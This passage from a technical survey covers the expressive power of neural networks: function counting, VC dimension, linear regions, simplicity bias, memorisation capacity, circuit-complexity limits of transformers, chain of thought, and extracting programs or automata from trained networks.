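Adding the first and last conditions gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0, but adding the middle two gives u + v + 2c > 0. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out the negation.

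Cover's formula comes from adding the points one at a time. A line that divides the old points also puts the new point on one side, so every old labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a line that gives this labelling can pass through the new point, because nudging the line then changes only the new point's label. Requiring the line to pass through a given point leaves one fewer free weight, so the count for p + 1 points and d weights is the count for p points and d weights plus the count for p points and d − 1 weights. For the square, three corners have 8 labellings, 6 of which allow a line through the fourth corner, so all four corners have 8 + 6 = 14 labellings.

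A unit with d weights can produce every labelling of up to d points, exactly half the labellings of 2d points, and a rapidly shrinking share beyond that. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) uses this to show that a unit can separate, on average, two randomly labelled points per weight.

With three or more inputs, the possible combinations of input values are the corners of a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent. These points are not in general position, so the formula gives only an upper limit. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that finding the exact number is harder, though mathematicians have found it for small cases.

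| Inputs | Yes-or-no functions | Functions one unit can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 |

### VC dimension

No such formula is known for networks with several layers, so researchers use a coarser measure. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) define the growth function Π(m) as the largest number of labellings an architecture can produce on a set of m points. An architecture shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. A threshold unit in the plane has VC dimension 3, because it can label the three corners of a triangle in all 8 possible ways but cannot label any set of four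 points in all 16.

Once the number of points exceeds the VC dimension, the growth function rises much more slowly than the number of possible labellings. By Sauer's lemma, an architecture with VC dimension v can produce at most (em/v)ᵛ labellings of m points, where e is about 2.718 and m is at least v. For v = 1,000 and a million points, the bound is about 10³⁴³⁴, compared with more than 10³⁰¹⁰²⁹ possible labellings.

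Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with N weights and L layers lies between c · NL · log(N/L) and C · NL · log N, for some constants c and C. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) still gives these as the best known bounds. By contrast, the VC dimension of networks of threshold units grows like N log N, regardless of depth.

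The ReLU bound can be much larger than N because an exact real number can store unlimited information. In the construction that proves the lower bound, each of n weights stores m binary digits, and each digit is the label of one point. To label a point, the first layer selects the weight that stores its label, and the later layers extract that weight's digits until they reach the label. With n = m = 1,000, a network with about 33,000 weights in 5,003 layers can produce any labelling of a million points.

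A thousand of the network's weights need a thousand binary digits each. If all 33,002 weights had 16 bits, the network would have at most 2⁵²⁸⁰³² settings and so could not shatter more than 528,032 points. The VC dimension of any network with N weights of b bits is at most bN. For a deep network with weights of ordinary precision, this bound can be lower than the one for real-valued weights.

Yang and colleagues proved similar bounds for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For inputs of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most a constant times NL · log(TN), so longer inputs raise the bound only slightly. The proof replaces softmax, the smooth rule these models use to weight earlier tokens, with a rule that uses only the highest-scoring tokens. The bounds are much larger for softmax with exact real arithmetic, but the bN ceiling applies to both versions.

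### Counting the flat pieces

Another measure of an architecture is how complicated a single one of its functions can be. A ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions and applies one linear formula within each. The four-line network that computes the larger of two numbers, a and b, has two regions, because it returns a where a is larger and b elsewhere.

Depth can multiply the number of regions. For x between 0 and 1, the function 2 · relu(x) − 4 · relu(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. Feeding its output back through the same formula gives a graph that rises and falls twice, with four pieces. Twenty such layers use 40 units and give more than a million pieces. A single layer of 40 units gives at most 41, since each unit can add only one bend. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the maximum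 number of regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

Trained ReLU networks have far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the number of regions along a straight line through the inputs, which is the product of (width + 1) over the network's layers. For three layers of 32 units, this is 33³ = 35,937. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted about 96 regions, or one per unit, in a network of this size along lines through images of handwritten digits. In a plane, the count started at about 96²/2 = 4,608. Training the network to memorise random labels, which should favour extra regions, raised the count only by a small factor.

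This happens because a unit adds many regions only if its input crosses its threshold many times. Repeated crossings require either very steep slopes or weights matched as carefully as those in the folding example, and random starting weights and ordinary training tend to produce neither.

Qi and colleagues found that harder memorisation tasks gave markedly fewer regions, whereas Hanin and Rolnick found a slight rise until the task became too hard and training failed. In both experiments, networks trained on the most extreme tasks hardly fitted their data, so a low count there may reflect failed training more than a limit of the architecture. Both experiments used small networks, partly because counting regions exactly takes a lot of computation. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that exact counting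 is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

### Universal approximation

Textbooks often mention that neural networks are universal approximators. In Bartlett and colleagues' summary, two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as we like. The theorem lets us choose the network's size after we have chosen the function and the permitted error, so it is consistent with a fixed architecture representing only a finite number of functions.

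A network can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits by adding up one unit for each input that should give "yes". For example, the unit relu(x − y + z − 1) gives 1 for the three-bit input (1, 0, 1) and 0 for the other seven. This construction may take as many as 2ⁿ units, or about 17 billion for 34-bit inputs. Many functions need far fewer. XOR, for example, needs only two, as relu(x − y) + relu(y − x).

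The number of weights needed to approximate a continuous function depends on the function's smoothness and number of inputs. Bartlett and colleagues cite a 2017 construction by Dmitry Yarotsky that approximates any function of d inputs with n continuous derivatives to within ε, using on the order of (1/ε)^(d/n) · log(1/ε) weights. With ten inputs and one derivative, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by more than a thousand. A limit on an architecture's VC dimension also implies a minimum error on some functions. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) uses such a limit to prove a minimum for transformers of a given size.

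### Which functions do most weights give?

Learning theory uses the VC dimension to estimate how many examples a learner needs, and by that standard most modern networks are trained on far too few. They can fit their training data in many ways, most of which give wrong answers on other inputs, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. Part of the reason may be that far more weight settings produce some functions than others, as with the threshold unit, where 40 of the 64 settings gave "always 0".

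In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. They checked that this network, which has 2,001 weights, can represent almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions from those inputs to that output. They then set the weights at random ten billion times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Some functions came up many times, although the chance of seeing any function twice would have been only about one in 10¹⁹ if all functions were equally likely.

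The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common function is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. By this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1%. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion samples are enough to check only the first ten or so.

The common functions were also simple. The researchers wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and measured how well it compressed, as a stand-in for its Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute. Every high-probability function had a highly compressible string.

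This experiment did not prove that the bias helps networks to learn, since some other feature of the architecture could be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias itself, using networks with tanh units, whose bias towards simple functions weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. Each network learned the right answers for 64 of the 128 inputs and then predicted the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit all the training answers, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but all of them did badly when it was very complex.

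Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions together still had most of the probability. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so simple and complex functions had similar total probabilities. The starting weights affected errors similarly in image recognition, although the researchers couldn't calculate the full distribution of functions there.

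These results suggest that the architecture largely determines which functions a trained network learns, and that training picks from functions that are already common among networks with random weights. Peleg and Hein tested this idea in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) by drawing random weights until a network fit the training data. These networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent, the usual training method. But drawing weights this way is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples.

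Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 training examples with a sampling method from physics. One of their networks had 75,958 weights, each +1 or −1, so there were 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. They estimated the accuracy of a typical network among those that classify every training image correctly. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical network classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 training images, the typical network reached 75.0% and gradient descent 88.5%. The architecture's own bias therefore explains more as the data grow, but gradient descent still had a clear advantage in this test.

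Only some neural networks have this bias toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found it in networks with random weights only when the networks had certain common components, such as ReLU units. Tanh units with large weights gave complicated functions. The researchers also built an architecture with no preference for simple patterns, but it was useless in practice. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a more philosophical objection. Classical theory has a proof that learning from a small class of functions leads to good predictions, but there is no such proof for choosing a simple function from a huge class, which helps only if the real pattern is also simple.

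The bias makes some functions less likely but doesn't rule out any that the architecture can represent, so it doesn't bound what a network can do. Teney and colleagues point out that complex functions need precisely adjusted weights, which random draws are unlikely to hit but gradient descent can still find.

### How many bits can training store?

The ceiling of 2ᵇᴺ functions also limits memory, because N weights of b bits each can hold at most bN bits of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much of this capacity training uses. They trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

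Encoding a training sequence takes 704 bits without the model and fewer with the help of its predictions. The number of bits the model has memorised is this saving, added up over the training data. As the number of sequences increased, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision went unused.

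These measurements also give a lower bound on the number of functions. If training can store k bits of random data in a network in a form recoverable from its predictions, then training can produce at least about 2ᵏ different functions. The largest model in the main comparison had 6.86 million weights and stored about 25 million bits at 16-bit precision. Its architecture can therefore represent between about 2 to the power of 25 million and 2 to the power of 110 million functions, and training can produce at least the lower number of them.

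The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is also a lower bound, because training might miss the best possible weights. Experiments on other models and data have found lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same kind of test on another family of transformers and found about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2.00 bits per weight in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. Experiments with made-up facts instead of random tokens have also given about 2 bits per weight, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

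All of these figures are tiny next to the training data of a large model. Morris and colleagues mention a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes and which was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.05% of the size of that text. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual samples until they reached capacity. With more data than they could memorise, the models memorised less about each sample and began to learn patterns that many samples share.

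## Which computations can a transformer carry out?

Counting weights shows that a fixed architecture can't compute most functions, but it doesn't identify any of those functions. Researchers have found more specific limits for transformers by translating them into circuits of logic gates.

An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes.

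Each circuit accepts inputs of just one length. A problem whose inputs can be any length therefore needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each length n. In the three classes below, circuit size can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | Depth | Gates | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | constant | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | adding two binary numbers |
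| TC⁰ | constant | the same, plus majority gates | finding whether most bits are 1 |
| NC¹ | grows like log n | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | finding whether a formula such as (0 AND 1) OR (NOT 0) is true |

A circuit can add two binary numbers without working through the digits one at a time, even though carries move from right to left. A carry reaches a position exactly when some position to its right has two 1s and every position in between has at least one 1. The circuit can check all these possibilities at once, so its depth doesn't grow with the length of the numbers.

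A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs lets it test whether at least k of the other inputs are 1, for any k. TC⁰ circuits can therefore compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, by checking for each odd k whether at least k inputs are 1 but fewer than k + 1 are. AC⁰ circuits can compute neither majority nor parity.

Evaluating formulas is NC¹-complete, meaning that constant-depth circuits can translate every problem in NC¹ into a formula evaluation problem. If TC⁰ circuits could evaluate every formula, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

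### Turning a transformer into a circuit

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates all the lists in every layer. An attention step computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives each position a weighted average of the lists at other positions. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is.

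Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a network lies in TC⁰ if its numbers have logarithmic precision, meaning at most c · log₂ n bits for an input of n tokens and some constant c. With 1,024 tokens and c = 2, that is 20 bits, which is enough to store a token's position but not the whole text. The proof builds the circuit from three kinds of piece:

- **Lookup tables.** A function of c · log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, or about a million for 20 bits. A circuit can use one AND gate to recognise each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit. With a row of NOT gates at the start, this has depth 3. Scores, divisions and the feedforward network all take this form.
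- **Sums.** An attention average adds up n numbers, which together have far too many bits for a lookup table. Majority gates can do the addition in some constant depth s.
- **Layers.** Each layer needs three lookups and two sums, one to total the scores and one to add up the weighted lists. Its depth is 9 + 2s, and all positions go through it in parallel.

Another lookup at the start converts the tokens to numbers, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + L(9 + 2s). This depth doesn't depend on n, so a longer text only makes the circuit wider.

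A circuit family can contain answers that no program could compute. For example, the circuit for inputs of length n could output whether program number n halts. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out for transformers by showing that a program with very little memory can print the transformer's circuit for any given input length.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no choice of weights lets a transformer evaluate every formula in one forward pass. Checking whether a formula's brackets match is easier, and Chiang (2024) notes in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that transformers can do it. A forward pass also can't solve every system of linear equations if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

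These limits apply to exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. A model might evaluate every formula of up to 200 symbols correctly and fail only on longer ones. A real model with a fixed context window is a finite automaton, so the theorem describes an idealised version that keeps the same layers as its context window grows.

Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because transformers process all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this parallelism also causes the limit, and they expect any equally parallel architecture to have similar limits.

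### How precision, attention and width move the boundary

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that transformers are limited to AC⁰ when they store each number in a constant number of bits. This is because rounding eventually stops them from counting. Suppose a network stores three significant binary digits and adds up a series of 1s. The total reaches 8 and stays there, because 9 is halfway between 8 and 10, the nearest numbers it can store, and rounds down to 8.

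Chiang proved that transformers stay in TC⁰ even if the number of bits of precision grows like a power of the input length n, because TC⁰ circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of that length.

This proof assumes that the computer adds all n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, but real hardware typically rounds along the way. Li and colleagues proved the TC⁰ bound with rounding after every addition, but only for fixed-point numbers. They left open whether the bound holds for floating-point numbers, which real models use.

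What a transformer can compute also depends on its type of attention. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results. With unique hard attention, each position copies from the single highest-scoring position instead of taking an average. The circuit then has no long sums and needs no majority gates, so the network lies in AC⁰ at any precision. Softmax attention, which real models use, does need the sums, as does average-hard attention, which averages equally over all positions tied for the highest score.

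A transformer's width, the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token, affects how much of TC⁰ it can compute. Li and colleagues showed that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if their width can grow as a power of the input length n and their weights can differ for each input length. If the width grows only like log n, they can solve strictly fewer problems. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that adding meaningless filler tokens to the input gives these narrower transformers room to compute the gates of a TC⁰ circuit, which lets them solve every problem in TC⁰.

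### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate tokens that a model writes and reads back before it answers. Each token is the result of a complete forward pass, so the next pass can start from a result that took many layers to compute. The circuit gets deeper with every token, and the computations the model can carry out depend on how many tokens it may write for an input of length n.

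Li and colleagues conclude that a transformer is still in TC⁰ if it writes only logarithmically many intermediate tokens. Suppose a model reads 1,024 tokens and writes ten intermediate ones, each 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can contain a separate copy of the model for each chain, check in parallel which chain the model would really have written, and output the answer that follows it. The number of copies grows polynomially with the input length, and the circuit's depth stays constant.

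If a transformer can write a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the input length n, it can simulate any finite automaton by writing down the automaton's state after each input symbol. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) also gives an upper limit on what the model can compute. An ordinary computer can reproduce the whole process in roughly n² steps, because each new token involves one pass over all the earlier ones.

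Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers that can generate polynomially many tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P. Any problem they solve is in P because a computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. They can solve all of P because they can simulate a Turing machine using one token per step.

The same simulation covers every Turing machine, however long it runs. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof of this for softmax attention with logarithmic precision. In that proof, attention can reach the whole text as it grows, whereas Schuurmans's systems needed software to manage text outside the context window.

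The content of the intermediate tokens matters. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots before answering and did no better than when it answered directly. Dots add positions, as filler tokens do, but don't carry results forward. Since the tokens are known in advance, a circuit can process them all at once.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A transformer has no tape to write on, and storing a copy of the tape in every token would take too much room. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token instead records what changed in one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. Suppose a machine starts at cell 0 and takes these five steps:

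| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | right |

The tokens don't include the cell numbers. To produce the token for step 6, the transformer has to work out which symbol the machine is about to read. Here is a slightly simplified version of how it does this.

1. **Recover the position.** The network counts a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. The five moves add up to 1, so the machine is at cell 1. Attention computes averages instead of sums, though, so it gives 1/5. At step 4 the same cell came out as 1/3, and at step 2 as 1. To make these comparable, the network also computes 1 divided by the number of moves, and rescales the two numbers together to a fixed length. The rescaling cancels the denominator and leaves a label that depends only on the cell.
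2. **Find the last visit.** Attention compares the current label with the labels of all earlier steps. Steps 2 and 4 both match, and a small adjustment in favour of later steps selects step 4.
3. **Read the symbol.** Step 4 wrote a 0, so cell 1 now holds 0. If the machine had never visited the cell, it would still hold its original contents.

The feedforward network then looks up the machine's rule for its current state and the symbol 0, and the model emits the token for step 6.

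The construction uses average-hard attention and slightly unusual versions of two standard components. It also takes a lot of compute. A program that runs for a billion steps, which might take a second on a laptop, would need about a billion tokens, each with its own forward pass.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups of different colours stand in a row, and someone reads out n instructions that each rearrange the row. The task is to say which cup ends up in front. The row has only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton can follow the instructions one at a time. A transformer can do the same if it writes down the arrangement after each instruction.

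A circuit can do this faster by working in parallel. Any two consecutive instructions have the same effect as a single rearrangement, so the circuit can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 instructions this takes ten rounds. The number of rounds grows like log n, where n is the number of instructions, which puts the problem in NC¹.

In 1986, David Barrington proved that tracking permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete. If a transformer could do this in one forward pass for inputs of every length n, TC⁰ would equal NC¹. The proof needs at least five objects because permutations of four or fewer have a simpler algebraic structure. Adding numbers modulo 7 also involves updating a running result, but the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a TC⁰ circuit can do it by counting how often each number appears.

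Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-object task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. With a chain of thought, even shallow networks did well. The intermediate results might have helped only by providing more training data, so the researchers also trained networks to predict those results without being able to read them back. These networks failed on longer sequences.

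A coding assistant has the same difficulty if someone asks what a variable will hold after a program has shuffled five values many times. But it can easily write the program that works out the answer:

```
for p in shuffles:
    cups = [cups[i] for i in p]
```

The TC⁰ bound limits the computation behind each token. It doesn't limit what the emitted program computes when someone runs it.

### What is proved and what is assumed

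Some of these limits are unconditional. Transformers with unique hard attention or constant precision can't compute parity for all input lengths, because AC⁰ circuits provably can't.

Logarithmic precision also allows an unconditional result. The permanent of a square table of numbers is like the determinant but with only plus signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Eric Allender's 1999 proof that TC⁰ circuits can't compute the permanent if a very fast program can answer questions about their wiring. Chiang later proved that transformers have circuits of this kind. So no fixed transformer of the kind Chiang studied can give every requested digit of every permanent in one forward pass.

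The claim about the five cups assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If TC⁰ equaled P, a transformer with logarithmic precision and enough width could solve every problem in P in one forward pass, and a polynomially long chain of thought would not let it solve any more problems. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question.

Three major results in complexity theory since then leave it open:

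- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it, as reported in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, Lean confirmed that OpenAI's algorithm beats exponential time, but the algorithm is still slower than polynomial. It therefore doesn't show that 3-SAT is in P, let alone whether everything in P fits into constant-depth circuits.
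- **Finding duplicates.** Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a proof, which Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in a long OpenAI paper, that any circuit for checking a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive a. TC⁰ allows far more gates than this. In fact, the problem is already in AC⁰, because a circuit can compare all pairs of items at once.
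- **Arithmetic circuits for the permanent.** In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof by Claude, checked in Lean, that circuits which only add and multiply need more than polynomially many steps to compute the permanent, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Logic circuits work on the individual bits of numbers and can do things that arithmetic circuits can't, so the proof doesn't carry over to TC⁰.

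### What transformers learn

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may never produce the weights that these constructions need. Their Turing machine simulation, for example, depends on carefully chosen weights.

One way to study the difference is to ask which tasks have a simple program built from a transformer's own operations. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language for writing such programs. A RASP program can select pairs of positions that meet a condition, average values over the selected positions (as attention does), and transform the value at each position (as the feedforward network does). For example, to check whether most bits are 1, a program selects every position, averages the bits and checks whether the average is above ½.

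RASP describes real transformers only loosely, so researchers have made stricter versions. One of these, B-RASP, allows only true-or-false values. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe a proof, using B-RASP, that generative transformers with unique hard attention and no information about positions can recognise exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with an ordering of positions. These include the set of strings in which every "a" has a "b" somewhere after it, but not parity.

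C-RASP programs can also count how many tokens so far meet a condition, and add and compare these counts. For example, a program can check that round brackets match by testing that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two totals are equal at the end. C-RASP is equivalent to a counting logic. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), softmax transformers can express this logic for inputs of any length. No C-RASP program computes parity, although TC⁰ circuits can do so easily. Transformers trained on short parity problems also tend to fail on longer ones, so C-RASP may be a better guide than TC⁰ to what transformers learn.

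Length generalisation means solving longer problems than those in the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies it for a one-layer transformer that writes down each intermediate state. The paper proves that gradient descent can teach this network to track permutations of five objects, a task beyond TC⁰ if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

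How well the network handles sequences longer than those it trained on depends on the task. On a task that resembles turning a dial with six positions, the network trained on short sequences and was almost perfectly accurate on much longer ones. On the five-object task, it could handle only sequences up to a constant multiple of the training length.

Huang and colleagues trace the difference to attention. At each step, the network has to find the next instruction among all those in the text. On the dial, exactly one turn leads from any given position to any other. With five objects, 24 of the 120 permutations move an object from one given place to another. These similar instructions draw some of the attention away from the right one, and longer texts contain more of them.

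Further training on the model's own answers can overcome this limit. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the model labels problems of a length it can already solve, trains on them, and can then solve problems twice as long. Going from 2 instructions to 1,024 takes nine doublings. After several rounds in the experiments, the model did as well on the five-object task as on the dial.

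## Can the procedure a trained network has learned be written out as a program?

A trained network is already a program, but a very long one that is hard to read. If a short program behaved the same way, programmers could read it, test it and prove things about it with their usual tools. Researchers have several ways of looking for such a program, and most of their successes have been with small networks trained for a single task.

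### Querying a recurrent network

A recurrent network with finite precision is a finite automaton with a huge number of possible states. Many of these states may behave identically, so a much smaller automaton could do the same job. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) searches for this smaller automaton with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs a way to check whether the network accepts a given string and whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. If the automaton doesn't match, L* also needs a string on which the two differ.

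Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. L* works as follows:

1. It starts with one state, for the empty string, which the network accepts.
2. The network also accepts 0, so reading a 0 can lead back to the same state. It rejects 1, so reading a 1 must lead to a new state.
3. The network rejects 10 and accepts 11. From the new state, a 0 therefore changes nothing and a 1 leads back to the start.
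4. Both states now have a transition for each symbol, so L* proposes this two-state automaton.

Running the network shows whether it accepts a string, but checking a whole automaton against the network is generally intractable, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare L*'s proposed automaton with a second, rougher one. They build the second by dividing the network's internal states into regions, starting with one, and treating each region as a single state. When the two automata disagree on a string, the researchers run the network on it. If L*'s automaton is wrong, they return the string to L* as a counterexample. If the rougher automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions. The process ends when the automata agree or time runs out.

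Every counterexample is a string on which the network differs from the proposal. But *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) points out that two approximations can agree with each other while both differ from the network.

Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. For random languages that needed ten states and used three letters, they compared the automaton with the network on 1,000 random strings of each of several lengths. On average, the two agreed on at least 99.8% of strings, even when the strings were 1,000 letters long. In 36 of 54 such experiments, the final automaton recognized exactly the language used to train the network. In another, the process stopped at a two-state automaton that was a poor match.

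The method also finds mistakes that ordinary tests miss. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". The network's behaviour was so irregular that a 134-state automaton predicted it barely better than chance on the training strings.

We could instead check each proposed automaton on random strings, which gives a statistical guarantee. By the rule of three, an automaton that agrees with the network on 3,000 new random strings disagrees on at most 0.1% of such strings, at 95% confidence. However, random strings rarely contain deeply nested brackets. In a test on matching brackets, random checks produced automata that could handle only two or three levels of nesting, compared with eight for the method that uses internal states.

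### Compiling known programs into transformers

Even if an extracted program gives the right answers, it may not describe how the network computes them. Checking this is difficult because nobody knows what procedure a trained network really follows. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built networks for which the answer is known, by compiling programs in RASP, the small language based on a transformer's own operations, into transformer weights. Their compiler works in six steps:

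1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. Work out which values each variable could take.
3. Turn each operation into an attention block or a feedforward block.
4. Put the blocks into layers, so that each comes after those it depends on.
5. Reserve separate places for each variable in the list of numbers that the transformer keeps for each token.
6. Fill in the weights.

For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled transformer, a feedforward layer marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention layer then averages the marks.

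Researchers can test an interpretation method by checking whether it recovers the source program of a compiled network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions collections of 121 and 86 RASP programs for this purpose. Lindner and colleagues regard passing such tests as a minimum requirement, because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones.

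They also found that a network can keep its answers while changing its method. They trained a compressed version of a compiled sorting network to match the original's final answers and the output of each layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs still differed noticeably from the original's. The original stored each token's target position as a row of 0s with a single 1, while the compressed network seemed to use one number. Such a difference matters for a bound on outputs only if the two methods give different answers on some untested input.

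### Training networks that convert to code

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer before training so that it can be converted into a program afterward. Each variable is stored separately, each attention head follows a simple matching rule, and each feedforward layer is a lookup table. Gradient descent can't directly adjust a choice between discrete options, so training starts with a probability for each option, gradually moves these probabilities toward 0 or 1, and then keeps the most likely option. Each part of the trained network translates directly into Python, so the program computes the same function as the network and the two don't need to be compared.

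Friedman and colleagues tried seven tasks, such as reversing a sequence, sorting it and matching brackets, on inputs of at most 8 tokens (16 for brackets). Accuracy was above 99% on five tasks and lowest, at 75.7%, on listing tokens in order of frequency. Accuracy fell on longer inputs, and in the hardest setting an ordinary transformer scored more than 50 percentage points higher. They mainly blame the training method, because for many of the tasks they could write a perfect program of the permitted kind by hand.

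An exact translation can still be hard to understand. One sorting program has about 300 lines, not counting a table of output weights, and relies on various rules of thumb. For example, one attention head attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling most of the later ones.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) get shorter programs from a restricted transformer by fitting formulas to its parts. Each attention head copies a single value, and each feedforward block usually takes only two numbers as input. After training, software checks whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest recent value. It then searches for a formula that fits each block's recorded inputs and outputs. On the task of computing the XOR of the last two bits, x and y, the extracted code simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which equals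 XOR exactly.

The programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they reached 0.99 on binary addition and 0.98 on matching brackets, but only 0.67 on dividing by three and 0.02 on simulating a particle in a magnetic field. The formulas are fitted to samples, so the match between program and network is only as good as those samples.

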